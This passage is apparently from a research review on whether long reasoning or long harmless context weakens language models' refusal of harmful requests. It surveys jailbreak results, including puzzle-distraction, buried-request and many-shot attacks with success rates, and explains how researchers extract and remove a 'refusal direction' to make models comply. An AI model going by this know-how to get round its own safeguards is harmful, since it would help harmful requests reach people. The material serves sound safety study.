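These models didn't get better or worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones so much as more or less willing to answer in general. A weaker refusal signal could produce the shift in Qwen, Olmo and Phi, but most of the shift would have to happen early. Ri and colleagues kept the first 20% of a chain of thought, produced eight answers from that point, and did the same with longer portions. If a fraction q of the answers are refusals, they measured the disagreement among them as:

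disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After 20% of the reasoning, its average was already below 0.2. The outcome rarely changed after that, so most of the chain had little influence on whether the model refused.

This doesn't rule out that very long puzzles affect refusal. The prompts weren't designed to prolong the reasoning, and fewer than 1% of the chains reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. Even if refusal is settled early in an ordinary chain, 40,000 tokens of reasoning about something else might still change the outcome.

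### Effort settings on other models

The clearest evidence that more reasoning can improve refusal comes from requests whose harmful purpose isn't obvious. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into scattered pieces, so that a model had to work out the aim. In documents of 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B gave a safe response 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. With no surrounding document, the figures were 72%, 91% and 92%. The measure is generous, because a response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the maximum score for harmful compliance, but the same rule applied at every setting.

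They also read the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B. With documents of 16,000 tokens, the model was safe in 7%, 60% and 76% of cases at low, medium and high effort. It pieced the request together without identifying it as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort, but in only 13.0% at high effort. Safety probably improved at least partly because the model identified the request's purpose more often. However, these chains of thought were much shorter than those in the puzzle attack, averaging 3,884 characters, or roughly a thousand tokens, at high effort.

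Other jailbreaks worked about as well at every effort setting. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested attacks that interfere with a model's safety reasoning, and two of them succeeded more than 85% of the time on the GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, the same models became much safer with more effort. So how much extra reasoning protects a model, if at all, depends on the kind of attack.

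Results for OpenAI's closed models add little. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), an attack on GPT-5 succeeded on 14% of HarmBench requests at minimal reasoning effort and 23% at low effort. It never succeeded at medium effort, but the service rejected most of those inputs with an error before the model produced anything, and the researchers suspected a separate filter. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and single attacks succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. Those attacks planted instructions in material the model was working with, so they tested whether it followed instructions from the wrong person. The small benefit from higher effort agrees with the direction of the o1 results.

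### Does it matter what the reasoning is about?

The subject of the reasoning may matter more than its length, which would reconcile these results. Reasoning about a request gives a model more chances to detect that it is harmful, while reasoning about a puzzle does not and might draw the model's attention away from the request.

The results of Fu and colleagues fit this well, because their models needed the extra reasoning to work out what the user wanted. *Strong but Brittle* also fits, because more reasoning effort gave no protection once an attack had interfered with the safety reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues provide the most direct support. They noticed distraction attacks that succeeded while the models spent a lot of reasoning on unrelated work. But they give no separate success rates for these attacks, and their finding about unusually long reasoning is only a correlation. A confusing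 prompt could produce both a long chain of thought and a mistake.

The content of a chain of thought also appears to affect refusal at a fixed point in the reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, for some prompts, two opening sentences with similar meanings could lead to completely different outcomes in models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In *SafeChain*, about 4% of chains judged safe led to an unsafe answer on StrongREJECT requests, compared with about 61% of chains judged unsafe.

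The main difficulty for this idea is the s1-32B pilot, where the model's longer reasoning was about the request and compliance still rose. Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi behaved much the same way in the experiments of Ri and colleagues. A narrower version of the idea could still hold, because a model can reason for thousands of tokens about how to fulfil a harmful request without considering whether to refuse it. The effect of longer reasoning would then depend on whether the model weighs up the request, and both training and the prompt influence that.

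Differences between models give this narrower version some support. GPT-OSS-20B, which learned through deliberative alignment to consult safety rules as it reasons, was the only one of Ri and colleagues' four models that refused harmful prompts more often when it reasoned longer. Most of the evidence that longer reasoning improves refusal comes from OpenAI's models, although forcing the DeepSeek-R1 models to reason longer also made them safer. Findings on o1 or GPT-OSS may not hold for models with little safety training, and vice versa.

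The narrower version is harder to test because a model that is already going to refuse will write about harm anyway. Ri and colleagues looked at places where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and found that 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. So a chain of thought that discusses safety and ends in refusal doesn't show that the discussion caused the refusal. To test that, researchers would have to control what the model reasons about.

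The remaining experiments don't help settle the question. GPT-5-mini was given a puzzle at every effort setting, and nobody knows how any extra reasoning was divided between the puzzle and the request. Wu and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning but not its subject, and the two tests on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6-Terra varied effort but not subject.

No experiment has yet varied both the length and the subject of the reasoning. Researchers could take one model and one set of harmful requests, keep the wording fixed, and have the model reason for either 500 or 10,000 tokens about either the request or a puzzle. If length alone weakens refusal, compliance should rise with length whatever the subject. If only the subject matters, 500 tokens of puzzle-solving should weaken refusal as much as 10,000. Refusal dilution instead predicts that a short puzzle will weaken refusal only a little and a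 long one will weaken it a lot, much more than equally long reasoning about the request.

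## Experiments that add harmless text to the prompt

A long harmless text might weaken refusal even if the model only reads it. Researchers can test this on ordinary chat models, which start answering as soon as the prompt ends. Researchers can also choose exactly how much text to add without changing the harmful request, which is harder when the model writes the text itself.

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, gave four models 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, either alone or with a long, harmless text on a related subject. A language model wrote the text, which did not contain the answer. The researchers did not disguise the requests or revise them after a refusal, so their results avoid two complications of Chain-of-Thought Hijacking. The table shows how many requests each model fulfilled.

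| Target model | Request alone (%) | With long harmless text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 58 | 54.5 |

The effect was large on Llama and clear on Qwen. The changes on Gemini and Mistral were about five and three requests out of 80, so they could easily be chance. Even the rate on Llama is far below the puzzle attack's headline rates, although those came from a search for a working prompt.

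The prompt also asked the model to respond on the basis of the text, which may have raised compliance a little by itself. That instruction can't explain the whole effect, because success on Llama, Qwen and Gemini increased as the text got longer. Shah and colleagues also estimated each request's chance of success from 100 runs. Adding some text and making fewer attempts worked better than spending all the tokens on repeating the plain request, for every total number of tokens they considered.

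### Not refusing and fulfilling the request

The percentages in the table come from a classifier that checks whether a response fulfills the harmful request. Shah and colleagues also report a non-refusal rate based on keyword matching, a method that greatly inflated the success rate of an older translation attack.

On Mistral, the non-refusal rate kept rising as the harmless text got longer, but the share of fulfilled requests fell slightly. The text seems to have made Mistral less likely to refuse and also worse at the task.

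The non-refusal rate is the more relevant measure of refusal dilution, but it would also rise if a model lost track of the request and summarised the surrounding text instead. The Llama result is more convincing because both measures rose together.

### Where the request stands

Shah and colleagues then kept the text at 20,000 tokens and moved the request through it. On Llama, both measures fell steadily as the request moved from the beginning to the end. Qwen fulfilled the fewest requests when they were in the middle, but it also refused least there, probably because it often overlooked them. It fulfilled more requests and refused fewer at the beginning than at the end. A GPT-4o agent that operates a web browser also complied more often when the request came before the rest of its prompt than after it.

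This seems to conflict with Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, where the request comes at the end of the puzzle and the attack still succeeds. The conflict may disappear if the effect depends on the distance between the request and the answer, not on the request's place in the prompt. When the request is at the end of the prompt, a chat model's answer comes right after it, while a reasoning model's chain of thought comes in between.

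| Arrangement | What lies between request and answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, request before the text | The long text | More compliance |
| Chat model, request after the text | Almost nothing | More refusal |
| Reasoning model, request at the end of a puzzle | The model's own reasoning | High compliance |

Some independent evidence suggests that distance weakens instructions. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, gave the small model Qwen3.5-4B a safety instruction at the start of the prompt and a jailbreak at the end, with varying amounts of text from old books in between. The instruction protected the model well when it was close to the jailbreak. Its benefit shrank as the book text grew, and eventually the model did worse with the instruction than without it. This shows that a safety instruction becomes less effective with distance, but distance may affect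 a harmful request differently.

The GPT-5-mini test fits the distance explanation less well, because the puzzle attack worked about as well at minimal reasoning effort, when the model presumably wrote little before answering, as at higher effort. A model may also restate the request late in its reasoning, which would bring the request close to the answer again.

Differences between the models could matter too. Shah and colleagues ran their position tests on chat models, while Zhao and colleagues attacked reasoning models with different safety training. Shah and colleagues also tried OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in initial experiments. The model refused a harmful task when asked directly and was more likely to comply when the same request was part of a long series of agent steps. They give no rates for either case.

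Rewording is the simplest explanation, since a disguised request may get past the model wherever it appears in the prompt. Shah and colleagues did not reword the requests, so a request at the end of the prompt was both recent and easy to recognize.

A harmful request in its original wording can also succeed after a long text, at least when the prompt begins with an instruction designed to make the model misbehave. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) put up to 128,000 tokens of examples or other text before a harmful question. In their main tests, which used such an instruction, the success rate rose sharply near the maximum length. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted, though the success rate still rose somewhat near the limit. The results therefore don't show that length alone defeats refusal when the request comes at the end.

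A direct test would put the original request before the puzzle in one prompt and after it in another, give both prompts to the same reasoning model, and count the tokens it writes before answering. Without such a test, rewording and distance are both plausible explanations, and both could easily contribute.

Before the puzzle attack, *Cognitive Overload Attack* (Upadhayay, 2024) also put the distraction first. It overloaded models with demanding tasks, then asked a harmful question, and reported success rates of up to 99.99% on models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

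### Related and unrelated text

Shah and colleagues found that, on Llama-3.1-8B, adding unrelated text weakened refusal much less than adding related text. The unrelated text was in HTML, so it differed in form as well as subject, but length alone still can't easily explain the result.

This result fits better with an explanation based on attention. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model largely ignores unrelated text, while related text draws attention away from the request. They didn't measure attention, and other explanations are possible. A long educational text might make the request look like part of a legitimate assignment. It might also give the model background that helps it produce a usable answer, which would raise the success rate without weakening refusal. The comparison counts only fulfilled requests, so it can't rule this out.

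Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, made a better-controlled comparison on four models, using 400 instructions likely to produce unsafe answers. They gave each instruction alone, with random words, with an unrelated document or with a related one, keeping the length of the added text the same. All four models were least safe with the related document, and random words had about the same effect as an unrelated document. Whether the document's subject was related to the instruction mattered less for the two Llama models than for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But the related documents covered subjects such as fraud or drug trafficking, so they were not neutral padding.

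In a separate test, Lu and colleagues varied the length of the added text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that, while the Llama models kept getting less safe as the text grew. The researchers had put the most relevant paragraphs into the shortest versions, so the longer ones contained a larger share of less relevant text. The continued decline on Llama is therefore good evidence that length has an effect, and the GPT results after 500 words are good evidence that this effect isn't universal.

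The headline figures in *LongSafety* exaggerate the effect of long documents because responses with documents were scored more strictly. GPT-4o responded safely to 73.7% of instructions alone and 40.4% with documents, which averaged 5,424 words across the benchmark. But the second figure counts an instruction as safe only if the model responded safely both with the instruction before the document and with the instruction after it. Even if the documents had no effect, two independent responses that were each safe 73.7% of the time would both be safe only 54.3% of the time.

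Kim and colleagues found that the content of the added text hardly mattered. On Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did meaningless Latin-like filler. They attribute the attacks' success mainly to context length, though with questions and answers, success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near 128,000. Models had already refused all 50 test questions without any added text, so adding text could hardly have lowered the success rate. Because they didn't compare related harmless text with unrelated text, their results don't contradict those of Shah and colleagues as directly as they seem to.

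A puzzle usually has nothing to do with the harmful request. If unrelated text has little effect because models ignore it, a puzzle might still weaken refusal because the model has to pay attention to it to solve it. A passage of equal length that the model could ignore should then have much less effect. Researchers could test this by telling the model either to solve the puzzle or to ignore it.

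### Long inputs for assistants and agents

Most recent models still rarely fulfil a plainly harmful request when it is buried in unrelated text. Fu and colleagues tested this as a control in their study of scattered requests, inserting each of 100 requests whole at a random place in text from books. Across 15 models, the average share of responses that did not fulfil the request was 100% with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception, falling from 100% to 72% and then 55%. The other 14 models still averaged 97% with 64,000 tokens, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%.

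These figures count a model as safe even if it never found the request, so they are not refusal rates. On harmless versions of the same task, GPT-OSS-20B recovered the request 95% of the time with no added text but only 75% with 64,000 tokens, so some of the apparent safety may come from failing to find the request. Still, if tens of thousands of harmless tokens reliably overwhelmed refusal, more than one of the 15 models should have shown a large drop.

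Agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, behave less predictably. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful agent tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens.

| Model | Refusal with no added text | Refusal as the added text grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% | Rose to about 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% | Fell to about 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens |
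| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Not stated | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit |
| GPT-5 | Very high | Did not fall |

The two figures for Grok differ because the paper's abstract gives about 10%, while the main text says that refusal halved. Either would be a large drop, but Grok's score on harmless tasks also fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may not have been about safety either, since its performance on harmless tasks halved. At these lengths, a change in the refusal rate may just mean that the model no longer follows its task.

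Agents can also become less safe for reasons unrelated to length. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared how models handled matched requests in ordinary chat and with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to unsafe tool calls when it had tools.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, separated the effect of prompt length from the effect of running the model as an agent. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent. The agent's prompt was longer, so they also padded the chatbot's prompt with harmless text to about the same length. They measured how well an internal signal associated with refusal distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.927 for the plain chatbot, 0.916 for the padded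 one and 0.740 for the agent. Two other models showed the same pattern.

Most of the loss came from the structured format of the tool descriptions in the agent's prompt. Rewriting them as plain text raised Llama's score to 0.885. Length alone had little effect, though the padding only had to match the length of an agent's prompt and was probably much shorter than the texts in the other experiments. Without a similar control, a drop in refusal during a long agent task is weak evidence for refusal dilution.

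The same problem affects *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, by Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), who tested 11 models on harmful requests that came with an image. Giving the models tools, such as image zoom, raised the share of requests they failed to refuse by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The share rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common with each additional tool call. The researchers suggest that the tools' output buries the original request. But a model that is going to refuse has little reason to keep calling tools, so willingness to comply could be causing the extra calls.

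In their next experiment, which avoids this difficulty, Takehi and colleagues inserted the request and image again just before the final answer. Failures to refuse fell by 7.6% on average. If that is a relative reduction, it undoes about half of the increase from tool use. The result supports the idea that distance between the request and the answer weakens refusal, but repeating the request might make a model more cautious even when no long text separates the first copy from the answer.

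## Measuring the refusal signal inside a model

To test refusal dilution, researchers need a number that is high when a model is inclined to refuse and low when it isn't. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to get this number from ordinary chat models. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models to explain the puzzle attack.

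### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded its activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, which belong to the chat format and come after the user's own words. For each layer and position, they averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

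This difference, r, is the refusal direction. Requests vary in subject, length and style, but averaging cancels out much of that variation, so r mostly reflects what sets the harmful requests apart.

Each layer and position gives a different direction r. Arditi and colleagues compared these directions and picked the one that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, with little other effect on the model. They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models comply with many harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

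The "refusal direction" is named for its effect on refusal in these experiments. It might represent harm or danger instead, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge, because the method compares harmful requests with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses a variant that measures refusal more directly, subtracting the average for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it refused.

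### From a direction to a number

The refusal component is how far an activation points along the refusal direction. To calculate it, researchers first divide r by its own length, which gives a direction v of length one. For an activation h, the component is then

R = ⟨h, v⟩

The angle brackets mean that each number in h is multiplied by the matching number in v and the products are added up.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average activation is (2.0, 1.8) on harmful requests and (0.8, 0.2) on harmless ones. The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which has a length of 2, so v = (0.6, 0.8). For two new activations, the components are:

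h = (2, 1): R = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

h = (1, −0.5): R = 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2

The first activation resembles those of harmful requests much more than the second does. In this example, the average component is 2.64 for harmful requests and 0.64 for harmless ones, so a positive component can be typical of a harmless request. Zero is therefore not a natural border between refusing and complying, and a value of R can be interpreted only by comparing it with the values for harmful and harmless requests at the same layer.

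R also depends on the length of the activation. An activation of (1, 0.5) points the same way as (2, 1) but is half as long, so its component is 1.0 instead of 2.0. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* avoids this by dividing R by the length of h, which gives the cosine similarity, 0.89 for both activations. If long reasoning only made activations shorter, R would fall and the cosine similarity would not. That might have little effect on the model's behaviour, because later layers rescale activations before using them. Zhao and colleagues define the refusal component as R, so reporting the cosine similarity next to it would help.

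### Removing and adding the direction

A number can go up and down with refusal without having any influence on it. To check for influence, Zhao and colleagues intervened in Qwen3-14B. They found the strongest refusal direction at layer 25 of 40, at the fourth token from the end of the prompt. To remove it from an activation, researchers subtract the component:

h′ = h − R v

For h = (2, 1), this gives (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose refusal component is zero. Components at right angles to the refusal direction don't change.

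| Requests | Intervention | Compliance before (%) | Compliance after (%) | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (JailbreakBench) | Direction removed | 11 | 91 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Harmless (Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions) | Direction added | 94 | 1 | Keyword matching |

Both changes are too large for ordinary judging errors to explain. Keyword matching counts nonsense as compliance if it contains no refusal phrase, which makes the second result more convincing. If adding the direction had merely broken the model, many of its responses would have been such nonsense, and the compliance rate would have stayed well above 1%.

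A random direction of the same length would be a useful control, since any large push might disturb a model's behaviour. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, ran such a control while studying a different jailbreak on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding a harm direction while the model wrote its response restored refusal for 48% of harmful requests. Random directions of the same length restored it for 14% on average, but the figure varied from 0% to 60% depending on the direction. The effects on Qwen3-14B are larger and include both increases and decreases in refusal, so they are unlikely to come from disturbance alone.

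The interventions are good evidence that this direction can control refusal in a reasoning model, but they don't show that a puzzle controls refusal in the same way. Removing the direction entirely is a much bigger change than weakening it somewhat, and a model might keep refusing until most of the signal is gone. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues wrote that a long puzzle dilutes the signal below a threshold, but comparing the normal signal with no signal can't locate a threshold.

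### One puzzle trace at six lengths

Zhao and colleagues found the most direct evidence for refusal dilution by measuring R after different amounts of puzzle-solving. They gave Qwen3-14B a puzzle followed by a request. The model's output contained reasoning about the puzzle, reasoning about the request, and a final response. They kept only the 47,000 tokens of puzzle reasoning and cut tokens from the middle to make versions of 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens.

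They then placed each version after the original prompt, ran the model once over the whole text, and calculated R from the activation at the last token. They did this with harmless requests, plainly harmful requests, and the same harmful requests inside a simple role-play jailbreak.

In the later layers, R fell for both kinds of harmful request as the puzzle reasoning got longer, but stayed about the same for harmless requests. The signal that normally separates harmful from harmless requests therefore weakened, at least at that token.

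This experiment is better controlled than the attack itself because the wording stayed fixed while the length changed, and no one searched for a prompt that worked. The disguised requests used an old jailbreak format and were not part of the puzzle, so rewording to fit the puzzle can't explain the decline.

Zhao and colleagues also measured R without any puzzle or chain of thought. Harmful requests produced higher values than harmless ones, with the largest differences in layers 25 to 35. For harmless requests, R was positive in the middle layers and negative in the last ones. The researchers interpret the middle layers as checking for harm and the last layers as holding the result of the check. This is plausible, but the change of sign is weak evidence for it because the formula uses a single refusal direction, found at layer 25, which may not represent the same thing at layers 15 or 39.

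They repeated the length experiment on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000 tokens, the most their hardware's memory allowed. R fell again, but less clearly. A smaller decline is expected over a narrower range, and it is reassuring that the same trend appears in a model from another developer with very different safety training.

The shorter range may also be closer to the conditions of the attack. If the limit of 8,000 generated tokens included the commercial models' hidden reasoning, most of the six lengths in the Qwen experiment were far longer than anything in the main test. The weaker GPT-OSS-20B trend would then be a better indication of what happened in that test.

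### Is the model only occupied with the puzzle?

The experiment measures R at the last token of the puzzle reasoning, before the model has started to reason about the request. Information about the request is of little use at that point, so a low value may reflect only that the model is still processing the puzzle.

The steady values for harmless requests don't rule this out. If a model deep in a puzzle is in much the same state whatever request follows, its refusal component would settle at about the same level every time. For harmful requests, the component would start above that level and fall towards it, while for harmless requests it would start near that level and stay there. Refusal dilution predicts the same pattern.

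More puzzle reasoning does seem to weaken the signal at that token. The open question is whether the signal is still weak when the model decides how to answer. A measurement at the start of the answer, after the model has reasoned about the request, would help to settle this:

| Where researchers measure R for a harmful request | If the model was only occupied | If the puzzle had a lasting effect |
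|---|---|---|
| End of a long puzzle trace | Low | Low |
| Start of the answer | Back to its usual level | Still low |

The later measurement matters for GPT-OSS-20B, for example, because its training encourages it to recall its safety rules. If it does so after the puzzle, R could be very low at the end of the puzzle and high a few hundred tokens later.

The length experiment doesn't show what the model would have done next, because the published procedure ends once R is recorded. It would be simple to let the model continue from each of the six versions and measure how often it refuses. If the refusal rate fell along with R, the case for refusal dilution would be much stronger. The decline in R would be real but have no practical importance if the model refused as often after 47,000 tokens as after 1,000.

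Zhao and colleagues linked R to outcomes in a separate comparison of successful and failed jailbreak attempts, but they measured it at the last token of the whole text, after the model had already written a refusal or an answer. A model that has just written a refusal is likely to have different activations from one that has just written something else, so even a clear difference between the two groups could be a result of the refusal rather than evidence of its cause. The length experiment doesn't fill this gap, because it measures the signal too early to show whether the model would refuse.

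The start of the answer is a better place to measure R, but a low value there could still be misleading. The real attack disguises the request, so R could be low because the model never recognised the request as harmful. Researchers would have to keep the original request, as in the length experiment, and change only the puzzle. They would also need to run each prompt several times, because the reasoning about the request could differ between runs.

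Researchers could also restore the missing signal. If a long puzzle lowers R, adding back the lost amount just before the answer should make the model refuse again, and removing the same amount after a short puzzle should make it comply. Kwon's experiments with a different jailbreak show that such a test is feasible. Adding the harm direction restored some refusals, and copying in activations from cases where the model had refused raised the refusal rate to 74%. A similar result for the puzzle attack would link the measured decline to the model's behaviour far better than removing the direction entirely does.

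Measuring R just before the answer might still miss part of what makes a reasoning model refuse. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They calculated one direction at the end of the prompt and another at the end of the chain of thought. When they left the original chain of thought in place, pushing the model away from refusal reversed only 39% of refusals with the first direction and 43% with the second, apparently because that text also carries part of the refusal.

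### A signal can be strong in one place and weak in another

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) gives another reason to be careful about measuring at a single token. The researchers copied activations between matched harmful and harmless prompts to see which activations caused a refusal. They found that small chat models build up the refusal signal most actively at the token right after the key harmful words, which may come well before the end of the prompt.

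In contrast to the puzzle result, Kwon found that a classifier could still detect harm in a model's activations when a jailbreak succeeded. The jailbreak in that study leaves the prompt unchanged and interferes at the start of the response. Under this attack, Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 97 of 100 harmful requests. Kwon trained the classifier on the activation at the last token of the prompt. Its average score was 0.975 for the harmful requests that the model fulfilled under attack, 0.966 for requests that the model refused without the attack, and 0.055 for harmless ones. The attack couldn't have changed these activations, because the model calculates them before the response begins.

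The strength of the harm signal at one position, such as in the prompt or at the end of a puzzle, doesn't by itself determine whether the model refuses. Even after 47,000 tokens of puzzle reasoning, the activations at the harmful request are exactly what they were before the reasoning began, and later tokens can still retrieve that information through attention. Dilution must therefore mean that the model uses those activations less.

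### What happens when the middle is missing

Zhao and colleagues cut out the middle of the puzzle reasoning, so all the versions begin and end with the same text. Differences in R between versions therefore can't come from the words just before the measurement. Stopping the reasoning after 1,000 or 11,000 tokens instead would have ended each version at a different stage of the puzzle.

However, the cuts damage the shorter versions most. The 1,000-token version is missing about 98% of the original and jumps from the first steps of the puzzle to the last, so it may refer to deductions that were removed. Only the 47,000-token version is the model's unedited text.

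A model might respond to such a gap, for example, by attending less to the reasoning that makes no sense and more to the rest of the prompt, including the request. R would then be high in the short versions because they are damaged and lower in the long ones because they are more coherent. Damage alone would probably affect R for harmless requests too, but if it made the model attend more to the request, R would rise mainly when the request was harmful, which is again the pattern Zhao and colleagues found.

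Cutting the puzzle reasoning also moves the request closer to the token where R is measured, because the request comes before the reasoning. The distance is about 1,000 tokens in the shortest version and 47,000 in the longest. The decline might therefore occur because distance weakens the request's influence, whatever text fills the gap, and solving a puzzle might have no special role.

Three further versions of the experiment would help to separate these explanations:

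- Replace the missing middle with harmless filler of the same length. If R falls just as much, distance matters more than the puzzle.
- Use puzzles of different sizes, so that the model writes complete traces of different lengths. If R still falls with length, the damage from cutting is not the cause.
- Cut the same number of tokens from different places. If R changes a lot, it depends on which steps are missing as well as on how many.

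Arditi and colleagues used a simple control of this kind when they studied a jailbreak that adds a string of optimised, mostly meaningless text to a harmful request. The string sharply reduced the similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length left it high. Added length therefore did not explain the drop, although they tested only one optimised string on one small model.

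In experiments by Pan and colleagues, padding a chatbot's prompt also had little effect on the refusal signal. But that padding was probably far shorter than 47,000 tokens, and the model only read it, so a very long text could have a different effect.

### Does one direction capture refusal?

All these measurements assume that a single direction adequately summarizes a model's inclination to refuse. If refusal depends on several directions, R could fall while another part of the signal stays strong.

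*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews two reasons to doubt the assumption that were already known by 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (not the group behind the puzzle attack) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different tokens. A jailbreak could therefore suppress refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

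The direction that Zhao and colleagues used comes from harmful and harmless requests, so it could mix the signal for harm with the signal for refusal. A decline in R might mean that the model no longer detects the harm, or that it still detects the harm but is less likely to refuse. Measuring both directions at each length would show which one changes.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, some involving safety and others involving incomplete questions or things the model can't do. They calculated a direction for each kind by subtracting averages in the same way, then measured the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few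 were close to zero.

A cosine similarity of 0.5 would be a serious problem for a measurement, because R would only partly detect a strong inclination to refuse. A refusal signal of strength 2 along a direction with that similarity to v would add only 1 to R.

Yet pushing the three models along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected how they worded the refusal. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions share a common core. But on a mixed set of harmful prompts, removing a direction taken from one kind of refusal usually stopped less than a quarter of refusals. Removing one direction calculated from all 11 kinds together stopped 87% in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. Removing a single direction can therefore stop most refusals, but the direction researchers find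 depends heavily on the prompts they use.

The overlap between kinds of refusal looks larger when the prompts are closely matched. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt for safety reasons and another because it can't know the answer, and it should answer the other two. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

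Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction halfway between the two. This sounds like stronger evidence of overlap than it is. For two directions with cosine similarity c, the share along the halfway direction is always

√((1 + c) / 2)

Even two directions at right angles, which have nothing in common, would score 0.71, so the similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 is the more informative figure.

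Son and colleagues found that the two kinds of refusal separated sharply only in the last layers, and suggested that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In the puzzle experiment, Zhao and colleagues saw R fall in the later layers. If Qwen3-14B also refuses in these two stages, part of that fall could reflect a change in its reasons for refusing while it remains committed to refusing. This is speculative, because Son and colleagues used short prompts and no long reasoning.

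The best support for using one direction comes from Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They tested how many directions it takes to control refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For requests that the models refuse because of their safety training, one was enough, and adding more hardly helped. But when the models were instructed to refuse everything, even five directions did not give reliable control. The puzzle attack targets refusals that come from safety training, so a single direction is a reasonable tool for studying it.

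Wang and colleagues also found that different methods of calculation produced different directions that controlled refusal about equally well. Having several directions that work makes it easier to stop a model's refusals, but it also makes the refusal signal harder to measure, because a researcher who finds that the component along one direction has fallen still has to check the others.

Kwon's results show that a single direction can miss information that predicts refusal. Under a weakened form of the attack, a Qwen model refused some harmful requests and complied with others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no single direction scored above 0.73 at predicting these decisions, while a classifier using the whole activation scored about 0.85. A single direction did work well in another small model, SmolLM2, so its usefulness probably varies between models. Zhao and colleagues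 could run the same kind of classifier on their puzzle traces, ideally at the start of the answer, to see whether it also loses the ability to predict refusal or only R does.

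## Measuring attention and switching off attention heads

Refusal dilution requires later tokens to draw less on the activations at the harmful request. Later tokens can reach those activations only through attention, so Zhao and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-14B and then switched off some of its attention heads.

### How extra text takes up attention

An attention head computes a score for each token from that token's activation and the current token's. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

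weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

A token that scores 3 gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of a token that scores 0. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 3, and the rest of the text is filler, n tokens that each score 0. The request's share of the attention is then

50e³ / (50e³ + n)

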